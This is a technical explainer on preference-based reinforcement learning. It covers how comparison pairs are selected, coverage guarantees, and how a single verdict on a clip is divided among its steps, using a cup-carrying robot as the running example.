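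In this small task, random pairs need extra comparisons almost entirely because the push is rare. A random pair that includes a push carries information of about 0.18 on average, against 0.20 for a matched pair, because the returns of two three-step runs can't differ by much. Random pairs are less informative when runs are longer. If each run had 50 steps and the robot did each step carefully half the time, the difference in return between two random runs would have a standard deviation of 5, and the average information would fall to about 0.07. That is still well above the 0.0066 for a pair whose returns differ by exactly 5, because many random pairs would have closer returns.

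Careless answers make pairs with a large difference even less useful. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assume, an answer about a pair with a difference of 5 carries information of only 0.0007. When the weaker clip wins such a comparison, the judge most likely answered carelessly.

All these figures depend on how consistent the judge is, because the model measures returns in units of the judge's noise. Researchers who simulate a judge have to choose that scale. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested tasks of up to 5,760 steps and rescaled the returns so that the judge's average preference probability was 0.9. At a probability of exactly 0.9, the slope is 0.09.

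Shorter clips contain fewer other steps that could affect the comparison, but they are harder to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out the situation.

### Coverage conditions in theory

Two theoretical papers state what a fixed set of comparisons must contain before a learner can rely on it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is linear in d known features and that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their condition uses the matrix

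Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

where xᵢ lists the differences in features between the two items in pair i, and n is the number of pairs. If Σ is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ\* − v)‖.

Here C is a constant, φ\* is the average feature vector of the best policy, and v is a reference vector the engineer can choose, needed because comparisons give information only about differences in reward. γ is again a slope of the form p(1 − p), taken at the largest reward the assumptions allow. The version for whole trajectories also assumes the engineer knows how actions change the state.

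The last factor measures coverage. It is small if the compared items often differed in the features that distinguish the best policy from the reference. For the cup robot, the entry of Σ for careful lifting is 0.5, because half of all random pairs differ in it, while the entry for pushing is 0.002. Since Σ enters through an inverse square root, the uncertainty about the reward is about 16 times as large for a push as for a careful lift. If the present policy never pushed, the comparisons would contain no information about pushing.

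The bound requires the data to cover the best policy, not every action. It applies to a pessimistic learner, which judges each policy by the least favourable reward that still fits the data well. Such a learner gives lower values to actions that the comparisons rarely show. Between always waiting and always pushing, it would at first favour waiting, which happens to be right here, because the data contain nine times as many waits. If the present policy had pushed past nine people in ten, it would at first have favoured pushing.

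Without pessimism, a learner can keep performing badly when some actions are rarely tested. The usual method fits the reward and then picks the action with the highest estimate. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem in which this method loses at least 0.1 in reward on average, however many comparisons it receives, while the pessimistic learner's loss shrinks towards zero. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the usual method's reward estimates improved along the directions that the data covered, but its policy still did badly.

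Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the linearity assumption. Their learner can use any set of candidate rewards that contains the true one, and they allow link functions other than Bradley-Terry. They define coverage as how far off a candidate reward can be on a target policy's advantage over a reference, divided by that reward's typical error on the pairs that people compared. Coverage is poor if some wrong reward fits the compared pairs almost perfectly but is far off on the target policy's advantage.

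The number of comparisons in the guarantee grows with the square of this ratio and with the square of κ, the reciprocal of the smallest slope that the possible returns allow. If returns can differ by 3, κ² is about 490, and if they can differ by 5, it is about 22,600. These worst-case figures are calculated as if the returns in every pair differed by the maximum, so they overstate the number of comparisons needed with a typical random sample.

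Zhu and colleagues assume that both trajectories in a pair begin in the same state, although they note that their results for single actions extend to pairs from different states. Zhan and colleagues draw the two trajectories independently and do not require a shared start. Even with a shared start, random pairs can still almost never test a particular action. Every run of the cup robot starts in the same place, yet on average only 0.018 of the 1,000 random pairs compare a push with a wait.

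Covering each step separately may not be enough either. Suppose the target is a robot that handles every cup carefully and always waits. Each careful step is twice as common under the target as in the data, and a complete run with a person in the doorway, a wait and two careful steps is 4.4 times as common. With 50 careful steps instead of two, the ratio for the complete run would be about 10¹⁵, although the ratio for each careful step would still be 2. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step separately does not guarantee a good policy when the feedback concerns whole trajectories, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. Jia and colleagues have since proved a more favourable result about state-action coverage.

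The ratio for complete runs matters in full only if the candidate rewards can assign any score to any trajectory. If the reward is linear in a few known features, the learner can combine evidence about careful lifting from every run in which it varies, and fairly few random comparisons may be enough. Even then, the guarantee concerns expected return, which the cup robot's pushes barely affect.

### Behaviours that occur together

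In the cup task, the push is independent of how the robot handles the cup, so the two are easy to separate. If the robot pushed only when hurrying, and always handled the cup carelessly when hurrying, no number of random pairs could show whether people disliked the push or the careless handling.

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, found real cases of this. Their reward model is a readable decision tree, so people can see its mistakes. In one task, a simulated car had to reach a goal whose position varied, but it always started facing right. Most of the successful drives in a fixed collection therefore went straight ahead. From the preferences of 62 people, the algorithm learned a reward that penalised leaving a narrow corridor along the car's starting line. Cars trained on this reward sometimes kept driving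 straight even when the goal was behind them.

In a maze task, most runs that reached the top third of the maze went on to the food there. The learned reward covered the whole top third, so the trained agent often gained no extra reward by continuing to the food.

The collection was only part of the problem. When a program judged the same runs by the true reward, the trained cars did as well as those trained on that reward directly, and the maze agents did only slightly worse. The human answers, about 600 in each task, were probably too imprecise to separate behaviours that so often occurred together. The method also spreads credit for a run evenly over its steps, which Bewley and Lecue blame for the failure in the maze.

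None of the trees learned from human answers tested the agent's action. They scored only the states that the agent reached. Bewley and Lecue are wary of generalising from this, but a reward based only on states can distinguish pushing from waiting only if the two lead to visibly different states.

### Experiments with random and selected pairs

Selecting pairs deliberately does not always make better use of the judge's time than drawing them at random. When Christiano and colleagues selected pairs on which their reward models disagreed, their agents did worse in some tasks than with random pairs. They ran each simulated robot task five times with 700 comparisons, and each Atari game three times with about 5,500. A program with access to the true reward made all the judgements, so the test does not show how well selection works when human judges make mistakes.

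*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a benchmark for that kind of question. It replaces people with simulated teachers who are irrational in various ways, and measures both how well each algorithm performs and how robust it is to the teachers' errors. The paper also analyses design choices, including how pairs are selected. Errors matter a great deal for selection, because a method that favours closely matched pairs gives the judge the comparisons where mistakes are most common.

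Selection can disappoint partly because the pairs that most improve the reward model may have little to do with what the policy is currently learning. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, identify this as a neglected fault in existing selection methods. For example, the cup robot's reward models might differ widely on two ways of dropping a cup long after the robot has stopped dropping cups. An answer would improve the reward model without changing the policy. Hu and colleagues instead match the questions to the current policy and also change how the agent reuses past experience. They report needing substantially less human feedback and practice.

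Random drawing can have the same fault. Bewley and Lecue note that if the pool of runs grows during training while answers arrive at a steady rate, early runs receive more comparisons than late ones. They also ran two tasks in which one person gave all the feedback, at first only on the first 100 runs. In a landing task, the learned reward favoured being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent learned to crash. When they spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, it learned to slow down and land softly. This was one person and one training run per condition, but the result agrees with what Christiano and colleagues saw when they collected all their feedback at the start.

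Concentrating on the current policy does not make a rare action more common, though. The cup robot's latest thousand runs still contain about one push, so a representative sample of them will include pushes at about that rate.

Random pairs did fairly well in the 2026 study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. Their method collects preferences between imagined trajectories, each described only by totals such as the number of critical cases in a pandemic and the strictness of the lockdown. Among pairs that differ in at most two totals, it picks the one on which the current reward estimates disagree most. The method needed far fewer comparisons than a standard reward model trained on random pairs of real trajectories. A second model, trained on the same kind of random pairs but given each trajectory's feature totals instead of its separate steps, came much closer to the method and sometimes matched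 it. At least part of the method's advantage over the standard model therefore came from how it described trajectories. The random pairs were also drawn from a favourable pool of trajectories, collected at many stages of training a policy on the true reward.

The same study shows how selection can go wrong. When the method used the simulator's raw variables instead of a short list of designed features, its rankings of trajectories were much less accurate. On the insulin task, their correlation with the true ranking fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 for another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that the selector tended to choose pairs that differed in irrelevant variables, where the reward estimates disagreed strongly but an answer revealed little about the objective. The change also gave the reward model worse inputs, so poor selection may not explain the whole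 drop.

Even an ideal selector can only choose from the pairs it is given. An engineer who draws ten candidates for each pair needed, as Christiano and colleagues did, would have 10,000 candidates for 1,000 comparisons of the cup robot, including about 20 pushes. Selection could raise the number of pushes that people see from 2 to 20, but the candidates would contain, on average, only 0.18 pairs that compare a push with a wait. To see that comparison regularly, an engineer has to create it, for instance by starting two runs at an occupied doorway.

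## How to build comparisons around a chosen state or action

The most direct way to compare pushing with waiting is to start the robot in the doorway with a person already there. In a simulator, the engineer saves that state and loads it twice. The robot waits in one copy and pushes past in the other, and its usual policy then finishes both runs. These two trajectories form a matched pair because they start from the same state and differ in a chosen action. Resetting to the saved state produces this otherwise rare comparison every time, so the engineer can easily collect the 20 or so needed.

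This method only works if the engineer has a simulator, or a real robot that can return to the same situation repeatedly with a volunteer in the doorway. The engineer also has to know beforehand that an occupied doorway matters. If the clip ends before the consequences appear, the judge has to predict them.

As in random pairs, the robot's other steps can affect the verdict. Ending both clips once the person has passed removes most of this noise, and so does using the same random numbers in both runs. The verdict is still relative. Waiting may be better than pushing, but a robot that waits in the middle of the doorway could still be blocking the person's way.

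The other methods relax one or more of these conditions. Some search for the states worth asking about, and others do without a simulator.

### Selecting pairs on which reward models disagree

An engineer who doesn't know which state matters can let a program look for it. One way is to pick the pairs on which the predictions of several reward models differ most, as Christiano and colleagues did. If three models give one clip in a pair a 95%, 50% and 5% chance of winning, the judge's answer will show that at least one of them is badly wrong. If all three predict 50%, they all predict that the judge has no clear preference, so there is little reason to ask.

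Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, measure disagreement about the label of a single step as

J = (1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

where m is the number of models, pᵢ is the set of probabilities that model i gives to the possible labels, and p̄ is the average over all the models. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. J is zero when the models agree.

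The models can agree and still be wrong. If the person has never judged behaviour involving an occupied doorway, all the models may score it like an empty one, and the program will never select it. Reddy and colleagues note that the uncertainty of neural reward models is difficult to estimate, especially early in training, so they also search for behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

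### Selecting pairs by expected information gain

The answer to a two-way choice carries at most one bit of information. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives the small yield of each comparison as the reason to choose questions actively. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, had earlier worked out a way to do so. Their method starts with a probability distribution over ω, the unknown weights of a reward that is linear in known features. It then looks for the question Q that maximises the expected information gain

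I(ω; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | ω, Q)]

where q is the person's answer, H is entropy (uncertainty, here in bits), and E is the average over the possible weights. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how unsure the person would be when answering. The best question is therefore one whose answer the program can't predict but the person can give confidently. Bayes' rule updates the distribution after each answer, and the search starts again.

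Suppose the program assigns equal probability to two possibilities: waiting is worth three points more than pushing, or the owner is in such a hurry that pushing is worth three points more. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, three possible questions compare as follows.

| Pair | Program's uncertainty (bits) | Judge's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical clips | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
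| A wait against a push, all else equal | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| A wait against a push, with the pushing clip five points ahead on other steps | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

An older criterion called volume removal gives the first two rows the same score. It is meant to pick the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate rewards, but its formula depends only on how evenly the predicted answers split. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question comparing two identical clips gets the highest possible score. The method works in practice because the search usually settles on some other question first, but it can still produce bad questions, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, robots learned faster with information gain, and people found its questions easier.

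Bıyık and colleagues also provide a stopping rule. The program subtracts a penalty for asking each question from the question's expected gain, and stops when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. This rule depends on the list of candidate rewards. If none of them has a feature for a person in the doorway, no question about pushing can have any expected gain, and the program may stop without asking one. Disagreement has the same weakness because it also measures information gain over a fixed set of hypotheses. The average divergence J equals the entropy of p̄ minus the average entropy of the pᵢ, which is the information gain from one label when the models are the only hypotheses and all are equally likely.

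A reward can be uncertain in ways that don't affect which policy is best. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses pairs to help find the best policy. It draws two hypotheses about the reward and the environment from its current beliefs, computes the best policy for each, runs each policy once, and collects a preference between the two runs. However, both runs start in ordinary starting states. In the cup task, both would meet a person in the doorway in only 1 pair in 10,000, even if the two policies always acted differently there. Agnihotri and colleagues also point out that developers of language models usually collect preferences in fixed batches, so they can't use each answer to choose the next question.

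### Rolling out both clips in a learned model

A robot without a good simulator can learn an approximate one from its own experience. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, train a neural network to predict how each action changes the state. To plan with this dynamics model, the robot simulates many action sequences from its current state, scores the predicted results with the reward model, and samples new sequences similar to the best ones. It repeats this process several times. At one random moment in each run, the program saves some of these simulated trajectories, which all start from the same state, and selects for comparison the pairs with the highest expected information gain.

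Liu and colleagues save trajectories from every round of planning, because those from the last round are so alike that people could not compare them reliably. The earlier rounds provide worse and more varied behaviour.

In a simple maze, with 60 preferences, this method reached the goal in all 16 test runs after 30 training runs. PEBBLE, an established method without a dynamics model, reached it in 81% of test runs after 100 training runs and in 100% after 200. But the new method had already used 1,000 runs to learn the dynamics, compared with 150 for PEBBLE's initial exploration. The extra runs are worthwhile only if several users can share the same dynamics model, which Liu and colleagues suggest is possible. All the preferences came from a program that made no mistakes and skipped pairs that were too close.

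To apply this method to the doorway, an engineer would save the imagined trajectories when a person is standing there instead of at a random moment. But a dynamics model trained on few pushes has little basis for predicting how the person reacts. If it predicts that people step aside, the judge will compare a polite wait with a push that looks harmless.

### Synthesising hypothetical behaviour

The method of Reddy and colleagues, called ReQueST, doesn't even need the robot to reach the doorway. It first records random behaviour and fits a generative model, which estimates how likely any starting state is and what each action leads to. It then searches for a trajectory τ that maximises

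J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the trajectory's likelihood under the generative model and J is one of four measures of usefulness. One is the disagreement score. Another is high predicted reward, which finds behaviour that the reward model may wrongly consider good. A third is low predicted reward, which produces examples of danger without putting the robot in any. The last is novelty. The person labels each step of the hypothetical trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral, the program refits the reward models, and the search begins again. These are absolute labels, although the paper notes that comparisons could take their place.

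The constant λ sets how realistic the trajectories must be. If λ is zero, the search can produce clips that make no sense to a person. If it is too high, the search produces only ordinary behaviour. In the cup task, a person is in the doorway once in 100 runs, so an occupied doorway lowers log p by log 99, or 4.6, compared with an empty one. The search will show an occupied doorway only if doing so raises J by more than 4.6λ, so a high λ would exclude the rare event the engineer wanted to ask about.

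In a navigation task with simulated users, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. Earlier methods recognised none, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

### Comparing two actions in one state

The judge need not watch a clip at all. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method in which a person looks at one state and chooses between two actions. A single frame of a video game can be enough. The method has no reward model, and treats the policy's own probabilities as a prediction of the answer:

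P(a⁺ ≻ a⁻ | s) = π(a⁺|s)^α / (π(a⁺|s)^α + π(a⁻|s)^α)

Here a⁺ is the action the person chose, a⁻ is the other action, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and α is a positive constant. The cup robot waits nine times in ten, so with α = 1 its policy predicts that people will choose waiting 90% of the time. Training adjusts the policy until its predictions fit people's choices. Since each choice is about a single action, nobody has to work out which step of a clip led to it.

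The judge's mistakes directly affect the robot's behaviour. If people choose waiting over pushing past 95% of the time and α is 1, the best-fitting policy pushes past one person in 20. With α = 0.5, the same answers give a policy that pushes past about one person in 360.

Anyone judging an action must also decide how far ahead to look. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a preference for what looks best now is hard to use because it holds only for that state. A preference for what is best in the long run is more useful, but the expert must know the outcome to give it. The cup robot might make room for someone by moving left or right, and both moves can look equally polite in a still image. If moving right leads into a corner, the robot will later have to back out across the person's path.

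Khorasani and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the best policy if judges compare the long-run values of the two actions. The proof applies to a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards some randomness. In their control experiments, the preferences came from a program's estimates of those values, so the results don't show whether people can judge those values from one frame. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to run the policy forward after each action and compare the expected returns, but this brings back the need for a simulator.

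### Alternative paths in one camera image

*CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) compares short paths, which show more of the future than a single action does. It starts from camera images in SCAND, a collection of recorded robot journeys among pedestrians. For each image, it generates four paths for the next few moments: the path the robot took, two copies of that path rotated clockwise and anticlockwise, and a longer or shorter path towards the side that an annotator thinks the robot should favour. An annotator then sees two of the paths drawn on the image and chooses the safer or more appropriate one. The comparisons are counterfactual because most of the paths show what the robot could have done but didn't.

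The four paths for each image make six pairs, so the 187,920 images yield 1,127,520 comparisons. Eight annotators compared the paths, two for each image, and they agreed 79.3% of the time. If they shared the images equally and took four seconds per pair, each would have needed more than 300 hours.

Seneviratne and colleagues use the answers in two ways. CHOP-SFT trains a navigation policy to imitate the path that won the most comparisons. CHOP-RFT fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the individual answers and trains the policy to score highly without straying far from its original behaviour. The researchers tested both methods on three existing policies, using journeys kept back from training. Compared with the same policies trained to imitate the recorded path, CHOP-SFT reduced the number of predicted paths passing within a robot's width of an obstacle by an average of 50%, and CHOP-RFT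 by 53%.

In 135 trials in places with pedestrians and obstacles, a four-legged robot reached its goal 20% of the time with the baseline policies, 49% with CHOP-SFT and 56% with CHOP-RFT. But one policy, ViNT, had more collisions and safety interventions after CHOP-SFT in two of the three settings (from 1.0 to 1.8 per run, and from 0.8 to 1.2). After CHOP-RFT, it had none in either setting. Each of these per-run averages comes from only five runs.

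The comparisons may not account for all of the improvement. An annotator suggested the direction of the fourth path, and CHOP-SFT favours that path when there is a tie, so the policies also learned from something close to a correction. The annotators also judged lines on a still image, so they had to imagine whether an approaching pedestrian would stop, speed up or step aside.

Annotators could also answer "both bad" or "no preference", but CHOP drops those answers from its preference data. A Bradley-Terry model can't easily use "both bad" because it learns only from the difference between two scores. But if all four paths in an image lead into a pedestrian and the annotators reject every pair, the reward model learns nothing from their answers. If they instead choose the least dangerous path, CHOP-SFT trains the robot to follow it. Adding a fifth path on which the robot stops would give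 them a better option.

### Counterfactual actions from safe and unsafe runs

Matched comparisons are easy with language models because people compare two answers to the same prompt, but recorded robot runs rarely pass through exactly the same state twice. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) constructs the missing second option for each comparison. The method starts with a policy that performs its task well but often unsafely, plus 100 safe runs and 20 unsafe ones. No person judges these runs; a run is safe if its total cost, a number supplied by the benchmark, is below a threshold.

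At each state in a safe run, the program draws an alternative action from the policy it is training and assumes that this action is worse than the recorded one. At each state in an unsafe run, it assumes that the alternative is better. It then trains the policy with direct preference optimisation, a method from language-model training that needs no separate reward model. The loss for each pair is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), β is a positive constant, and

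Δ = log[π(a⁺|s) / π₀(a⁺|s)] − log[π(a⁻|s) / π₀(a⁻|s)]

with π₀ standing for the original policy. The loss falls as the policy becomes more likely than before to take the action assumed to be better, relative to the other one. An additional term makes the policy imitate the safe runs. Without it, performance on the task collapsed early in training.

For the cup robot, a few unsafe runs can be more useful for building these pairs than many safe ones. The policy chooses to wait for a person nine times in ten, so its alternative to a push in an unsafe run is usually a wait, which is the comparison the engineer wants. When a safe run already contains a wait, the policy's alternative is usually another wait, and the pair provides no information.

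The assumed labels can be wrong because they come from the run as a whole. A safe run may include a careless lift, and the program will treat that lift as better than a careful alternative. Verma and colleagues count a mismatch when the recorded and alternative behaviour have different safety labels. They report that mismatches fell from about 70% to 62% during training on one task, and from 54% to 38% on another. These percentages are hard to interpret as error rates, because a useful pair should differ in safety.

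The trained policies stayed within the cost limit on 11 of 12 simulated tasks, whereas the original policies exceeded it on all 12. The average normalised reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65, although Verma and colleagues describe the original performance as retained. On one task, the reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41.

### Similar clips and unknown dangers

The two clips in a pair should match in everything except the behaviour being compared, where they should differ clearly. If they match too closely in that behaviour as well, the comparison gives little information. In the Bradley-Terry model, one comparison gives information p(1 − p)x² about the reward for a feature, where p is the probability that the judge prefers the first clip and x is the difference between the clips in that feature. Suppose each extra metre per second adds one point of reward. Comparing speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second,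 which differ by 0.2, gives information of about 0.01. Comparing speeds of 4 and 6 gives 0.42, about 42 times as much, even though the judge's answer is easier to predict.

A more serious problem is that an engineer can only build comparisons around dangers that somebody has thought of. Suppose that in one run in 500 a child reaches for the cup, and nobody has considered what the robot should do. A thousand random pairs would include about four such runs, while 20 pairs staged at the doorway would include none. ReQueST's search for novel behaviour helps a little, but its generative model learns from recorded behaviour and is unlikely to generate a child if the recordings contain none. Since the doorway needs only about 20 comparisons, an engineer who can collect 1,000 can cover several known dangers and still draw most of the pairs at random.

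## How a verdict on a whole clip is divided among its steps

A matched pair isolates an action only if somebody chose that action beforehand. In most comparisons the clips differ at many steps, and the person gives one verdict covering all those steps, but the policy has to learn what to do at each one.

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, illustrate the problem with a two-step trajectory with a return of 1. The first step may have earned 1 and the second 0, or both may have earned 0.5. Knowing the exact return is not enough to tell which, and a comparison gives less information than the return.

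### When other trajectories settle the split

Suppose a robot's two steps are gripping a tray and setting it down. A run in which it does both gently has a return of 1, and a run in which it does both roughly has a return of 0. Either the gentle grip earned the whole point, or each gentle step earned half a point.

A run with a gentle grip and a rough set-down can distinguish the two splits, because it shares one step with each of the other runs. Its return is 1 under the first split and 0.5 under the second. A person who follows the Bradley-Terry model would prefer it to the rough run 73% of the time under the first split and 62% under the second, so about a hundred answers would usually show which split is right.

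If the robot always handles both steps the same way, this mixed run never appears and the split stays undecided. The same is true of any behaviours that always occur together. A wrong split does no harm while the robot keeps handling the steps alike. But if the learned reward gives the whole point to the grip, then once training lets the robot vary the two steps separately, it gets no reward for setting the tray down gently.

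*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gives a general test for whether a change to the scores affects the predicted verdicts. Each comparison is a row of a matrix X, with one column for every state-action pair. Without discounting, an entry is 1 if the pair occurs in the preferred clip, −1 if it occurs in the other, and 0 if it occurs in neither. Any change to the scores that gives zero when multiplied by X leaves every predicted verdict the same.

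In the tray example, the columns are gentle grip, rough grip, gentle set-down and rough set-down. Comparing the gentle run with the rough one gives the row (1, −1, 1, −1). Moving half a point from the grip to the set-down changes the scores by (−0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). Multiplying this change by the row gives zero, so the splits before and after the move predict the same verdict. Comparing the mixed run with the rough one adds the row (1, −1, 0, 0). Multiplying the same change by this row gives −0.5, so the two splits now predict different verdicts.

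Real data leave much more of the division undecided. One of Hejna and colleagues' data sets has 2,500 clips of 64 steps, with a verdict on every possible pair, about 3.1 million in all. If no step occurs twice, these verdicts provide at most 2,499 independent equations for 160,000 step scores. Comparing the same clips more often helps to determine each clip's total score, but not how to divide it among the steps. Since robots rarely revisit a state exactly, any link between the step scores of different clips has to come from the neural network, which tends to give similar scores to similar steps.

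A policy can be good even if the split is inaccurate. Wu and Sun prove that the average shortfall of their algorithm's policies shrinks towards zero in tasks with a certain linear structure, even though the learned reward for any single step may be inaccurate. The proof relies on differences in reward between whole trajectories.

### Adding up a reward for each step

When a person chooses clip A over clip B, the loss for the summed reward model of Christiano and colleagues is

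−log P(A ≻ B) = −log σ(R̂(A) − R̂(B)).

This assumes that the verdict depends only on the two sums, and that each score depends only on the state and action at that step.

If the model gave the chosen clip a probability p of winning, the verdict pushes up the score of every step in that clip with strength 1 − p, and pushes down the score of every step in the other clip with the same strength. A single verdict therefore divides credit equally among a clip's steps. If a step occurs in both clips, the two pushes cancel, which is why matched pairs are so useful. Otherwise, separating good steps from bad ones requires combining many verdicts.

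Policy training then uses the scores one step at a time. But the model is fitted only to rank whole clips correctly, which it can do even if its scores for individual steps are badly wrong. Taranovic and colleagues criticise this mismatch as a distribution shift, because the model receives whole clips during its own training and single steps during the policy's training.

### Learning the policy directly from preferences

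Hejna and colleagues' method, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), has no separate reward model. It uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for some randomness as well as for its return. With α as the weight on randomness, the best policy π\* satisfies

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s).

The optimal advantage of an action is thus α times the logarithm of the probability that the best policy takes it. If people judge by regret, their verdicts depend on sums of these advantages. CPL replaces the unknown advantages with the log-probabilities of the policy it is training, which gives the loss

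−log σ(α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺) − α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻)).

The plus signs mark the steps of the preferred clip and the minus signs those of the other. Training makes the preferred clip's actions more likely relative to the other clip's. For one-step clips from the same state, the loss is the one Khorasani and colleagues use to compare two actions.

CPL assumes the regret model, and Hejna and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons recover the best policy if that model holds. CPL also prevents the learned advantages in a state from all being too high or too low by the same amount. The probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so training can't add a constant to all their logarithms.

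With limited data, CPL has the same difficulty dividing credit among steps as a reward model, because its loss also depends on sums over each clip's steps. Many policies can fit the verdicts equally well, including some that favour actions that aren't in the data. To choose between them, Hejna and colleagues give the losing clip less weight in the loss, which favours policies that make the recorded actions likely. This keeps the robot close to familiar behaviour but doesn't determine which step led to the verdict.

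P-IQL first learns a score for each step and then trains a policy on those scores. CPL succeeded more often than P-IQL on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World when each clip appeared in one comparison, and on all six when a program compared every pair. These policies received the positions of the arm and objects as numbers. With camera images and one comparison per clip, the two methods did about equally well. The program judged clips by estimated regret, so the labels suited CPL's assumption.

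### Weighting whole segments: PAWS

Taranovic and colleagues respond to the mismatch by using the learned scores only as totals over segments. Their method, PAWS, first fits an advantage model with the usual summed loss. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded segments, giving more weight to those with a higher total advantage A(τ):

maximise Σ_τ exp(A(τ)/λ) Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ).

A small λ concentrates the weight on the best few segments, and a large λ spreads it almost evenly. In the Meta-World tests, Taranovic and colleagues set λ so that about 10% of the segments effectively counted.

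PAWS gives every action in a segment the same weight rather than dividing the verdict among them. This works best if the quality of behaviour stays much the same throughout the segment.

The researchers tested PAWS on ten Meta-World tasks with segments of 64 steps. A program made the comparisons using the action probabilities of the best available policy.

| Method | Average success with 50 comparisons | Average success with 500 comparisons |
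|---|---|---|
| Imitating all the data equally | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| CPL | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8% | 78.3% |
| PAWS, transformer network | 51.6% | 78.2% |

The Preference Transformer uses a reward model that can take earlier steps into account. PAWS clearly outperforms it with 500 comparisons but barely does with 50. All these figures are peaks reached during training, so they are probably higher than an engineer would get by stopping at a preset time. In a smaller test on two tasks, ten people each made 50 comparisons per task. PAWS with the simple network opened a door in 86% of attempts, compared with 77% for the best other method. The difference on the button-pressing task was within the margin of error.

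A more direct test of the mismatch keeps the advantage model and changes only the policy update. When Taranovic and colleagues weighted each action by its own learned advantage instead of the segment's total, average success with 500 comparisons fell from 78% to 67% for the simple network and to 63% for the transformer.

They also varied segment length. With one-step segments, the two kinds of update are identical. The success of the single-action updates dropped sharply as segments grew to about 16 steps and stayed low beyond that, while PAWS was much more stable. They used more comparisons for shorter segments (20,000 pairs at 32 steps against 10,000 at 64) to keep the total number of steps about equal. Fewer verdicts might therefore explain some of the drop, but PAWS had the same reduction and its success fell much less.

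In another experiment, they trained the advantage model once on 64-step segments and cut the segments into shorter pieces only for the policy update. Success fell from 78.2% with full segments to 75.8% with pieces of 32 steps, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8. Apparently, the model's total for a full segment is more reliable than its estimates for the pieces within it.

The data came from four policies of different skill, so a segment was likely to be good or bad throughout, which favoured PAWS. Taranovic and colleagues expect that single-action weights would do better if quality varied randomly from one action to the next, and they list segments that mix good and bad actions as a weakness of PAWS.

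The cup robot's push is such a case. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the robot waits for a person nine times and pushes past one once, and that it handled the cup with average care in the nine runs where it waited. Suppose also that the advantage model is exactly right, and that it scores a perfect run 0 and subtracts one point for each careless step or push. With λ = 1, PAWS would train a policy that pushes past 8% of people if the robot handled the cup carefully in the run with the push, but only 1.2% if it was careless both times it handled the cup. Weighting the doorway step by its own correct advantage would give 3.9% in either case. The effect of the cup handling would average out over many pushes, but a thousand runs contain only about one push.

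### Updating on segments without an advantage model: SP3O

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, train the policy on segment comparisons without fitting any model of reward or advantage. Their procedure runs the current policy, cuts the trajectories into segments of L steps, and pairs segments that may start in different states. It asks for several verdicts on each pair and converts the proportion into an estimated difference D. If 73% of the answers favour segment A over segment B, for example, D is 1. Without the clipping that keeps updates small, the loss is

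−(1/N) Σ D(A, B) · ∏_A [π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)] · ∏_B [π′(a|s)/π₀(a|s)].

Here N is the number of pairs, π₀ is the policy that produced the segments, and π′ is the policy just before the latest update. Each product runs over the steps of one segment. At the start, all the ratios are 1, and the update changes the log-probability of every action in A with the same strength, D. As with the summed reward, only averaging over many pairs can separate the good actions from the bad.

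Assmus and colleagues assume that people add up the rewards in a clip and then consider how well the current policy would do afterwards. Unlike the regret model, this doesn't require people to know the best possible behaviour. If people estimate the policy's later performance correctly and the policy is still π₀, the average update points in the direction that increases expected return fastest.

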